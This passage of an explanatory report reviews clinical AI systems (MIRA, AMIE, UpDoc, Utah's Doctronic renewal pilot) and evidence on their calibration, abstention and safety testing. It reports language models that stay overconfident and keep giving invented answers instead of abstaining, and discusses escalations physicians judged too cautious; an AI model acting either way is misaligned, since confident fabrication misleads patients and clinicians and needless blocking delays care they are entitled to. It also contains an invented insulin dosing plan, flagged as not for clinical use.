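The biopsy is the best choice when the probability of vasculitis is between 7.5% and 70%. In a patient who bleeds easily, it might subtract 9 points instead of 3. It would then never be the best choice, because even a perfect test adds at most 8 points in this example. With the same 30% probability of vasculitis as before, this patient should have the drugs without a biopsy.

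Gorry and colleagues compared the program's advice with that of experienced kidney specialists, and the two agreed on the test or treatment in 14 of 18 test cases. The sample was small, and specialists had supplied the program's probabilities and values, so the agreement mainly shows that the calculation could reproduce specialists' judgement. It doesn't show that patients would have done better by following the program's advice.

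MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics without calculating probabilities or valuing outcomes. Several hundred rules linked findings to conclusions, and each rule had a certainty factor between −1 (definitely false) and 1 (definitely true). If two rules supported the same organism with factors of 0.6 and 0.5, MYCIN combined them as 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. This calculation uses no prior, so 0.8 does not mean that 80% of such patients have the organism. MYCIN then chose drugs to cover every organism with enough evidence. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), Yu and colleagues had eight infectious disease experts judge treatments for ten patients with meningitis, without telling them which came from the program. The experts rated 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5% to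 62.5% for five specialists from Stanford's faculty. This suggests that a program can recommend reasonable treatment without calibrated probabilities, at least where one drug covers several of the likely causes.

### MIRA and AMIE

In June 2026, *Nature* published studies of two systems that use language models to choose treatments. A German team developed Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action (MIRA). The other system was a version of Google's AMIE for managing illness over several visits. Researchers tested both on simulated patients.

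MIRA worked inside an isolated copy of a hospital's electronic record system. It could look up the patient's data and chat with a second AI agent, which played the patient using histories from clinical notes. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, MIRA had eleven tools with more than 85,000 options between them. It could order and interpret tests, prescribe drugs, schedule procedures and admit the patient.

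The cases came from more than 500 real emergency department visits. Nature Asia's *人工知能:患者管理のための医療用AIモデル* (2026), which carries the journal's press summary, gives MIRA an average diagnostic accuracy of 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for a panel of six physicians from different specialities. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* gives the same percentages for 311 cases, so the physicians may have seen only some of the full set. FT中文网's *AI medical tools match or surpass doctors for advice* reports 87.1% for MIRA, across eight conditions that include appendicitis and blood clots in the lung. If that figure also refers to 311 cases, the two reported accuracies for MIRA differ by about two cases, compared with its lead of about 30 over the physicians.

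The test covered only eight conditions, far fewer than emergency doctors see, so it can't show how often MIRA would diagnose appendicitis in a patient with a harmless stomach ache, or how it handles a disease outside the group. The simulated patient's answers also came from notes that a doctor had written after asking questions. Those notes are probably fullest on whatever the doctor thought relevant, which makes the interview easier than one with a patient nobody has questioned yet.

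TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes MIRA's treatment decisions as safe and in line with clinical guidelines. That assessment covers only the decisions, because the real patients had already been treated and nobody could observe how they would have fared on the drugs MIRA prescribed. The kidney program had the same limitation in 1973, although its developers at least wrote down how much they thought each outcome was worth.

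A doctor who manages a long-term illness has to check whether the last treatment worked, order follow-up tests and adjust the drugs. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) extends AMIE to do this by having it consult clinical guidelines and formularies, which are lists of approved drugs. The system uses Gemini, which can process very long texts, so it can consider the guidelines and the patient's earlier visits together.

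One study compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scripted cases from five specialities, each with several visits by text chat. AMIE and the physicians managed the cases about equally well overall, but AMIE's choices of tests and treatments were more precise and followed guidelines more closely. AMIE also did better on the harder questions in RxQA, a new multiple-choice test about medicines.

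| | MIRA | AMIE for disease management |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | AI agent answering from the notes of real emergency visits | 100 scripted cases with several visits |
| What it could do | Take a history, order tests, prescribe, schedule procedures, admit | Take a history, recommend tests and treatments, revise the plan at later visits |
| Compared with | Six physicians from different specialities | 21 primary care physicians |
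| Main result | Diagnosis correct in about 87–88% of cases, physicians 78% | Management as good as the physicians', and closer to guidelines |

The guideline results are somewhat tilted in AMIE's favour because the case writers based the scenarios on guidance from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and on BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors. A system designed to consult guidelines should do well on cases that have an answer in one. Many real patients have several illnesses whose guidelines conflict, or can't tolerate the recommended drug, and a good doctor will then depart from the guideline.

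Neither system's treatments have been shown to help patients, and better diagnosis does not guarantee better outcomes. The Hindustan Times cites a 2026 trial in Kenya in which AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. Both research teams said their systems needed more work before clinical use. But both systems ran on language models that were already outdated when the studies appeared, as The Decoder points out, so current models might do better.

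### UpDoc: insulin doses within a clinician's limits

MIRA could choose among 85,000 actions, but only in a simulation. UpDoc, a phone app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin, is allowed to adjust that one drug in real patients. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared it in a letter of 23 December (FDA, 2025) as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an earlier program for adjusting insulin that was already on the market.

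FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how UpDoc divides the work between clinician, patient and app. A clinician prescribes the app and enters a plan for each patient, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rule for adjusting the dose. The clinician also sets safety instructions for high or low blood sugar that is not an emergency. The patient reports readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by voice, by text or through a connected meter. The app works out the next dose from the clinician's rule. People with type 1 diabetes must not use it.

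According to Steptoe's *The FDA cleared its first patient-facing LLM*, a language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. MoBayes divides its work the same way. The following plan is invented, and nobody should use it to adjust insulin. The patient takes 20 units each night, and the clinician has set a maximum of 40.

| Morning blood sugar (mg/dL) or symptom | Instruction |
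|---|---|
| Any of the last three readings below 70 | Take 4 units less and alert the clinic |
| All at least 70, average up to 130 | Keep the same dose |
| All at least 70, average above 130 | Take 2 units more |
| Average above 130, dose already 40 | Keep the same dose and ask the clinician to review the plan |
| Reading missing, or patient confused, vomiting or faint | Give no dose and direct the patient to help |

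Every row of this plan leads to a definite action, which a tester can check before any patient uses the app. The remaining risk is wrong or incomplete input. Suppose the patient's last three readings are 150, 145 and 68. The last one is too low, so the dose should drop to 16 units. If the app transcribes a spoken 68 as 168, the average is 154 and the same rule raises the dose to 22, even though the calculation is correct. A connected meter avoids this mistake, but a patient can still forget to mention feeling faint.

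The company's application contained no clinical study. It relied on software documentation and on usability studies showing that patients and clinicians could operate the app safely. Some evidence for the general approach comes from a 2023 randomised trial published in *JAMA Network Open*. According to DHInsights, the technology behind UpDoc helped patients in the trial reach the right insulin dose sooner, take their insulin more reliably and control their blood sugar better than standard care did. But the trial had only 32 patients and took place before the company existed.

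The FDA also approved in advance a list of changes the company can make without applying again. It can raise the highest dose clinicians may enter, average a different number of readings, redefine the symptoms of low blood sugar and add dosing rules for meals. Each change has to pass a set of tests, and the dose must still come from a fixed calculation. But several of these settings determine when the app stops or reduces a dose, so a later version could do so in different circumstances from the version the FDA reviewed.

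The FDA summary does not require a clinician to approve any particular number of early doses. Clinicians exercise control through the plan and a web portal that shows how the patient is doing. The summary also does not assign liability if a dose harms somebody, which this kind of clearance does not cover. UpDoc announced its clearance only in June 2026, along with $18 million in funding and pilots at Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA clears first LLM medical device*. The announcement included no pilot results.

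### Prescription renewal in Utah

Utah's pilot could eventually go further by letting an AI system act without a clinician setting limits for each patient. In the pilot, a system run by the telehealth company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. State law doesn't allow software to do this, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend specific rules for a company. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms and, despite its title, has signatures from October 2025.

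The agreement covers Utah residents who already have a prescription for one of 192 listed medicines. The system can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

Patients first prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The system then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records between doctors and pharmacies. Next, it asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests.

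Several things stop a renewal:

- If the system can't confirm the patient's identity or read the prescription, it declines the request and gives an address for technical support.
- If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
- Conflicting information, a possible complication of the drug, or a case outside the guidelines also sends the request to a physician.
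- The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point.

The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complicated cases but does not list them, so a reader can't find out which symptom stops a renewal of a particular drug or how recent a kidney test must be. The clinician who prescribes the UpDoc app enters its limits, and so at least knows what they are.

The number of renewals that physicians check decreases in three phases.

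| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the system has issued it |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

With 192 drugs on the list, 250 patients is little more than one per drug. The list ranges from vitamin C to flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause them, and the agreement applies the same phases to both. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a stricter rule, under which physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The list has nine classes, so physicians could check up to 2,250 prescriptions before the system acts alone. The signed agreement sets the threshold in patients and doesn't mention classes.

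### Who is liable

Doctronic is responsible for operating the system safely, and anyone it harms can still sue. The company must also cover claims against the two state offices that signed the agreement. In return, the state's licensing division will not take action against Doctronic for renewals that follow the agreement. It gives similar protection to a clinician who is named as the prescriber but never deals with the patient. In the later phases, a prescription may therefore carry the name of a clinician who has not looked at the case.

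Doctronic has malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the system to the same standard as a physician. But TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability when errors injure patients. The contract preserves a patient's right to sue but doesn't define what would count as negligence by software, so a court might have to decide.

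Utah can't waive federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that federal law does not permit AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

### What Utah has reported

In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot and objected that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The board argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because the doctor has to check for side effects and interactions and consider whether the drug still works. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician approving every renewal. This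 answers the concern about current patients, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later phases.

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic's analysis rated its disagreements with physicians as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because most measures of it were due in later phases.

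The state has also released results for the first five months. As TechTarget reports, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and considered 69% of the escalations appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, this works out as follows:

| System's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
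| Renew | Wanted more information first | 65 |
| Pass to a physician | Appropriate | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Too cautious | 87 |

The 65 renewals in the second row matter most for the later phases. In phase 1, the physician can ask for a laboratory result before the patient gets the drug. If the system performed the same way in phase 3, all 65 would go to the pharmacy, and a 5–10% sample would include between three and seven of them. Most of the 65 might be harmless, since the blood tests doctors ask for often come back normal. The percentages don't measure how many of those patients should not have had the drug.

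Agreement also cannot show that the physicians were right. They judged the case from the information the system had gathered, so they would probably miss a side effect that the system had not asked about and the patient had not mentioned. AMIE's reviewing physicians had the same problem with incomplete histories.

Access to medical records could supply some of the missing laboratory results. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require this access for renewals, and compared the pilot with the information doctors usually have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is reasonable because many doctors renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, but a doctor in the patient's usual practice can normally open the record if something looks odd.

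Doctronic had supported its application with its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care visits. The company's AI gave the same leading diagnosis as the clinician in 81% of cases and a matching treatment plan in 99.2%. In at least 18% of cases, the AI and the clinician disagreed about the disease but agreed on the treatment. The kidney program's developers would have expected this when two diseases share a treatment. However, the visits were for new complaints, so the study provides little evidence about whether the system can tell when a long-standing prescription has become unsafe.

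The agreement ran for 12 months from its signing in October 2025, with one possible extension of up to a year. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October 2026. By then Utah had announced another renewal pilot, with August AI. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the new pilot ranks about 148 medicines by risk and starts with the safer ones. It also has clearer liability terms, better access to health records and outside evaluators, which address several weaknesses in the first agreement.

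### Why a narrow task can have explicit stopping rules

Lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on Doctronic's list, causes a persistent cough in some patients. A cough can also come from a cold, asthma or lung cancer. A renewal program can follow the rule "if the patient has a new cough, pass the request to a physician" without identifying the cause. The rule works for all four causes, including any that the designers forgot.

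A diagnostic program can't stop at every unexplained symptom, as that rule requires, because the symptom is the reason the patient came. It has to decide which coughs are worrying, and that depends on the probability of each disease and the harm of missing it. A designer can add warning signs, such as coughing up blood, but a patient with lung cancer may have none of them yet. In the chest-pain example, the program had never asked the patient in danger about exertion, and a rule about answers can't catch that omission unless it also specifies which question to ask.

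For renewals and insulin, designers can write the questions in advance because somebody else has already made the diagnosis, the program can take only a few actions, and doctors know the main ways each drug causes harm. So a designer can require an answer to every question on a short list and block the renewal if one is missing.

Stopping a renewal until a physician reviews it can also harm the patient. Someone who runs out of apixaban, an anticoagulant on Utah's list, loses protection against stroke while waiting, whereas a week's delay hardly matters for a vitamin. The treatment threshold also applies to renewals. It depends on the harm of continuing an unsuitable drug and the harm of interrupting a suitable one, so the right amount of caution differs from drug to drug. Utah's office described overcaution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, a position that is easier to defend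 while a physician reviews every request promptly.

The original diagnosis can also be wrong or out of date. A patient who takes a drug for heartburn may really have heart disease. If the drug seems to help a little and the patient reports no change, the program may follow every rule correctly and still renew the wrong treatment.

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two of Utah's newer pilots, which have broader tasks. Expect Fitness uses questionnaire answers to assign diagnosis codes for pelvic floor problems and then drafts exercise plans, which physical therapists review at first. Nolla Health's system can prescribe treatment for mild to moderate acne. It is supposed to pass more serious conditions to a clinician, but it can only do so if it recognises that a rash is not ordinary acne.

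## What calibration evidence exists and how much is needed

A program that passes its doubtful cases to a clinician must be able to recognise them. If it relies on its own probabilities to do so, someone has to compare those probabilities with what the patients turned out to have. This comparison requires more patients than measuring accuracy does, and developers have seldom published one.

### Measures of calibration

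In this example with invented figures, a program estimates the probability of acute coronary syndrome for each of 1,000 patients. The example uses only four probability values to keep the arithmetic short.

| Stated probability | Patients | Cases expected | Cases found | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 30 | 6% |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 36 | 12% |
| 40% | 150 | 60 | 48 | 32% |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 26 | 52% |
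| All | 1,000 | 140 | 140 | 14% |

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability along the bottom and the observed rate up the side, so a well-calibrated program's points lie on the diagonal. Here the two points on the left lie above the diagonal and the two on the right lie below it, so the program understates low risks and overstates high ones, although its average stated probability is exactly right.

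Statisticians describe this pattern with a fitted line:

log odds of disease = a + b × log odds stated by the program

Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1. It is negative if the program's probabilities are too high overall and positive if they are too low, and here it is 0. The calibration slope is the value of b when both a and b are fitted to the data. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the program's probabilities are too extreme. In this example the slope is 0.56 and the fitted a is −0.63. The fitted line turns the program's 2% into 5.7% and its 80% into 54%.

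Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the stated and observed rates, weighted by the number of patients in each group. The gaps are 4, 2, 8 and 28 percentage points, which gives an ECE of 0.052. ECE doesn't show whether the program is overconfident or too cautious.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting disease as 1 and no disease as 0, so lower scores are better. This program scores 0.111. Giving every patient a probability of 14% would score 0.120, and correcting the program's four probabilities would lower its score to 0.105. Because the score combines calibration with discrimination, a program can have a better score than another and still be worse calibrated.

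The program's most dangerous error barely affects these figures. The program gives 500 patients a 2% probability of acute coronary syndrome and sends them home because that is below the 4.8% threshold. Thirty of them have the syndrome, rather than the predicted 10, so their real risk is 6% and they should all have gone to emergency care. Correcting the probability for this group would improve the Brier score by only 0.0008.

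### How an average hides errors in rare diseases

The problem gets worse when a program covers many diseases. Suppose a program covers 49 diseases and gives a 2% probability of acute coronary syndrome in a group of patients where the real figure is 6%. It overstates the probability of reflux by 4 points and is right about the other 47 diseases. The average error per disease is 8 points divided by 49, or about 0.16 of a percentage point, which makes the program look almost perfect.

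Misses can cluster in the same way. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) tested language models on synthetic patients, 640 of whom needed action beyond a routine visit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra missed 2.2% of these, or about 14 patients. Eleven of the misses were among 25 patients with pancreatic cancer.

The pancreatic cancer figure is a miss rate, not a calibration error. A well-calibrated program will often miss a rare disease in patients who have it, because the disease was unlikely given their answers. To measure calibration for pancreatic cancer, a researcher has to count how many of the patients given a certain probability of the disease actually had it. Developers should report both the miss rate and the calibration error for each dangerous disease.

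### When the program decides when to stop

A program that chooses its own questions also chooses when to state its final probability. This does not harm calibration if the program's model is correct. In the earlier example with a commit threshold of 0.80, the program diagnosed reflux at a probability of 85.7% and was right in 85.7% of those cases.

This works because, with a correct posterior, the share of patients with the disease among all those who gave the same answers equals the stated probability. The decision to stop depends on those same answers, so stopping can't select for patients without the disease. Even a program that keeps asking until the probability of some disease passes 95% stays calibrated.

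When a program's model is wrong, committing to a diagnosis only above a threshold probability tends to select the cases whose probability is overstated. Suppose 900 patients have given answers that imply a 70% probability of reflux. The program's estimates are right on average but scattered, with 50% for 300 patients, 70% for another 300 and 90% for the rest. With a threshold of 85%, it commits only for the 300 at 90%, of whom 210 (70%) have reflux.

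The other 600 patients get another question. Suppose it adds no information but scatters the estimates again in the same way. Another 200 patients now reach 90%, and 133 more do so after a further question. The program has then diagnosed 633 patients in total at a stated 90%. About 190 of these diagnoses are wrong, three times the 63 that a 90% probability implies. Real programs don't start afresh after each question, so the effect may be smaller. A program whose estimates are generally too cautious could instead be right more often than it states.

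A test that stopped every interview after the same number of questions would not reveal the problem here, because the average stated probability and the observed rate are both 70%. CaRDI's error bound has the same limitation. The main calibration test therefore has to use the program's real stopping rule and the probability it gives when it commits to a diagnosis.

Measuring calibration separately by interview turn, disease and patient group helps to locate errors. Calibration that worsens with each question suggests that the program is counting evidence twice. A program can be calibrated for adults overall while understating coronary risk in women and overstating it in men.

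Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested whether extra information makes a language model more accurate or just more willing to commit to a diagnosis. They took 50 cases from DDXPlus, the collection of synthetic patients used for MoBayes and CaRDI, and showed a model 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence. The model could diagnose, ask for one more finding or defer to a clinician. In 105 instances where Qwen 3.8 asked, they compared the effect of the finding it chose with that of one picked at random. Qwen then committed 67.6% of the time with the chosen finding and 57.1% with the random one, but its rate of correct diagnoses did not reliably improve. The difference in commitment rates was borderline statistically significant, so this is only tentative evidence that extra information can make a model more willing to commit without making it more accurate.

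### Language models' stated confidence

Developers can get a confidence figure from a language model by asking it for one, by using the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text as it writes the answer, or by asking it the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree.

Models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, were nearly always overconfident when asked to state their confidence as a number on open-ended medical cases. Agreement among 15 repeated answers usually separated right diagnoses from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.79 depending on the model. Agreement was fairly well calibrated when researchers counted matching diagnoses, but when they scored similarity of wording, the scores clustered between 0.8 and 1.0 whether the answer was right or wrong.

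Repeating a question can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used repetition to test several models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The best performers were all overconfident, and smaller models were worse.

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six later models in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*. Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams, 100 in each of 20 specialties. After each answer, it rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

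| Model | Correct | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 but more overconfident. Calibration also varied by subject. Mean expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident.

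Some of this measured error is probably chance. With 100 questions per specialty, a perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time would still have an ECE of about 0.02 if all its answers fell in one confidence group, and about 0.05 if they fell evenly into five. The best results may therefore be close to perfect calibration, but an ECE of 0.141 is too large to be due to chance alone.

A model that gives its diagnoses 80% probability and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0.10 because it is too cautious. An ECE of 0.10 therefore doesn't mean that at least one in ten recommendations will be confidently wrong, although Boie and colleagues also write that it does.

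Calibrating a model is also easier on exam questions than in an interview, because each question gives all the relevant facts at once and lists a few answers, one of which is correct. AMIE had neither advantage in the Boston clinic, where its confidence poorly predicted its errors.

### Whether models decline to answer

Several research groups have removed the correct answer from exam questions to test whether models detect the omission. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, added an "I abstain" option and described it to the models as a safety-critical decision. Leading models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct option in a test based on 500 medical questions. Models differed widely in their ability to abstain, and some kept giving invented answers with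 high confidence.

One explanation is that exams train models to guess, because a guess may earn a point and a blank earns nothing. That can't fully explain the results here, since the models were told that abstaining could be the safe choice. *CLEAR* (2026) gave models an explicit "I don't know" option, and GPT-5.2 used it in fewer than 1% of cases. Only four of 17 models shifted towards it as the researchers expected.

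The wording of the task has some effect. Machcha, Yerra and Gupta (2026) found in *Knowing When to Abstain* that models were consistently more cautious when given an explicit option to abstain, whereas using larger models or more elaborate prompts brought little improvement. Training may help more. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, untuned models scored at most 0.057 for accuracy in recognising uncertain diagnoses in hospital records, while versions trained for the task scored between 0.594 and 0.658.

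A test can also penalise confident mistakes. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, in which 16 models interpreted 200 radiology cases and rated their confidence. A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero. Claude Fable 5 had the best score of the models, 758 of a possible 2,000 points, although Gemini 3 Pro gave more correct answers. Radiologists scored 988.7. The researchers say several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. The scoring method would also suit systems that interview patients, although that is a different task from reading scans.

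In Yang and Wu's test, Qwen 3.8, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra were given identical evidence in 200 situations and disagreed on what to do in 137 of them. When all the evidence had been shown, Qwen still asked for more in half the cases, Gemini in 6% and GPT in 2%. The models weren't told that no evidence remained, so asking for more was not necessarily unreasonable. But a clinic that replaced one model with another would change which patients got a diagnosis without a clinician.

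### Early differentials and newer models

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 written cases, from the first differential to treatment. The team at Mass General Brigham in Boston ran each case three times and collected 16,254 responses. The models often failed more than 80% of the questions about the differential diagnosis. According to Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), the models found the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the information.

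The 80% figure needs some care because the scoring was all-or-nothing. A model had to select every correct disease from a list and no incorrect ones, so a differential with one extra disease counted as a complete failure. In a regression across all the questions, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differentials than on final diagnoses, a much smaller gap. The models also ran with their optional reasoning settings off.

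Rao and colleagues conclude that the models settle on a single answer too early. The results are consistent with that, but the researchers didn't ask the models for confidence figures, so the study can't show whether the models were overconfident. Marc Succi, the study's corresponding author, told Medical Economics that differential diagnoses had improved little since his group used the same questions in February 2023.

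MedSafe-Dx covers newer models but tests a different skill. Each model read a summary of a patient's symptoms and history and could not ask questions. It then listed up to five diagnoses and could flag one as dangerous. The benchmark had 900 scored cases and 20 models, six of which appear here.

| Model | Serious cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
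| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.9% | 34.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 23.1% |

The newest models missed about as few serious cases as GPT-5.2 but flagged far fewer harmless ones. These figures suggest that current models are quite good at spotting serious cases from a complete written summary. They don't measure whether a model would ask the questions needed to produce that summary.

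The benchmark has serious limitations. Cortico sells clinical software, and two of the highest-ranked models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote the reference judgements that Cortico used to check its labels. Cortico also set aside cases whose right answer was unclear from the summary. In an earlier audit, 27.0% of the models' answers to such cases were unsafe according to the reference judgements, compared with 14.8% for the cases Cortico kept. The models gave a probability with each diagnosis, but the safety score is based only on the flags.

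### What developers have published

The table lists the main results for the systems described so far. "Real patients" means people who used the system, or whose doctors used it, rather than cases from old records.

| System | Accuracy | Calibration | Abstention or escalation | Real patients | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorry's program | 10 of 12 bone tumours, 3 of 9 heart cases | None | None | No | None measured |
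| Leeds program | 92% at Leeds, 48–59% in three Scottish hospitals | No comparison with observed rates in the main trials | None | Yes, thousands | Fewer needless operations and perforated appendices |
| MoBayes | 70–82% in its main tests | None directly; 28 of 32 diagnoses right at 95% or above | Abstains below a threshold | No | None measured |
| CaRDI | 96% | Loss exceeded its bound in 6.9% of cases | None | No | None measured |
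| MAI-DxO | 83% of journal cases, 80% of emergency cases | None in the preprint | Benchmark required a diagnosis | No results yet | None measured |
| AMIE in Boston | First diagnosis right in 56% | Uncertainty similar for right and wrong diagnoses | Every patient also saw a clinician | Yes, 98 with follow-up | No comparison group |
| MIRA | 87–88% | None in press accounts | None in press accounts | No | None measured |
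| Doctronic renewals | Physicians agreed with 91% of recommended renewals | None | Passed on 28% of requests | Yes | No serious incident reported; benefit unproven |

None of these entries gives a calibration curve for real patients at the point when the system commits to a diagnosis. The Leeds program has the strongest evidence that patients benefited, but that evidence doesn't show that the program's probabilities caused the benefit. The accuracy figures come from different patients and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

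### From old records to a randomised trial

A cheap first step is a retrospective test on old records that the developers did not use to build the program. This can reveal gross errors in the probabilities before any patient uses the program. But a record contains only the answers to questions that a doctor asked. If the program asks whether exertion brings on the pain and nobody wrote that down, the researchers must leave the answer blank or have a model invent one, as the gatekeeper model did in the test of MAI-DxO.

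The diagnoses in the records also have to be right. Cortico Health Technologies audited the labels of an earlier version of its benchmark and found that 37 of 142 disagreed with a reference based on medical literature. Errors on that scale could make a well-calibrated program look badly calibrated, or hide poor calibration.

An external test repeats the evaluation at hospitals that supplied none of the data. The Leeds program shows why such tests matter. The developers should finalize the program and its thresholds beforehand, because adjusting them to the new hospital's results would make those results training data.

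In silent running, the program works on current patients while clinicians give their usual care without seeing its output. An interviewing program can't be entirely silent, because patients have to answer its questions. A clinic could have patients complete the interview before an appointment, store the result where the clinician can't see it, and let the clinician take a fresh history. The Boston study of AMIE was close to this, but many clinicians read the AI's report first.

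Silent running also needs follow-up, because patients seldom have the test that could reveal a missed diagnosis when both the program and the clinician rate serious illness as unlikely. Researchers have to contact these patients weeks later and check for admissions to other hospitals, or missed cases will count as successes.

In supervised use, a clinician can change the program's advice before it reaches the patient. Studies at this stage should test whether clinicians notice the program's mistakes. The software should save each probability before anyone edits it, because the final diagnosis reflects both the clinician and the program.

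Only a randomised trial can show whether patients do better. The trial has to measure missed emergencies, needless referrals, delays and recovery, because a more accurate diagnosis may not change any of them. It needs about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed emergencies from 1% to 0.5%.

Calibration still has to be checked after the trial, because disease rates change with the season and with referral patterns, and suppliers replace their language models, as happened during AMIE's Boston study. A hospital can often correct a general drift by refitting the intercept, and then the slope if it has enough cases. But recalibration changes which patients cross the commit threshold, so the hospital has to measure calibration again at the new stopping points.

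### How many patients a rare miss requires

Suppose a program reassures 300 patients and follow-up finds no missed emergencies. If the real miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The result is therefore compatible with a miss rate as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 3,000 patients and no misses, this upper limit falls to about 0.1%. When no misses are found, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients.

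A single miss raises the number of patients needed by more than half.

| Misses found | Patients needed to rule out a rate above 1% | Above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

By this rule, even if physicians had found no harmful renewals among the first 250 patients in Utah's pilot, the real rate could have been as high as 1.2%.

A low rate of missed emergencies among reassured patients can also be a poor test of the program, because emergencies may be rare in that clinic. If 0.5% of patients have one, a program that reassures everybody has a 22% chance of missing none among 300 patients. A better measure is the share of emergencies the program catches. To show that it catches at least 99%, researchers would need about 300 patients with emergencies and no misses, which would mean enrolling about 60,000 people in that clinic. They could study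 a hospital where emergencies are more common, but patients with emergencies there may be sicker and easier to recognise.

Checking low probabilities is just as demanding. If a program correctly gives 1,000 patients a 1% probability of having a disease, about 10 will have it, but the number could easily be anywhere from 4 to 17 by chance. The few hundred cases needed for a basic calibration curve therefore provide little evidence about whether the low probabilities at which a program sends patients home are accurate.

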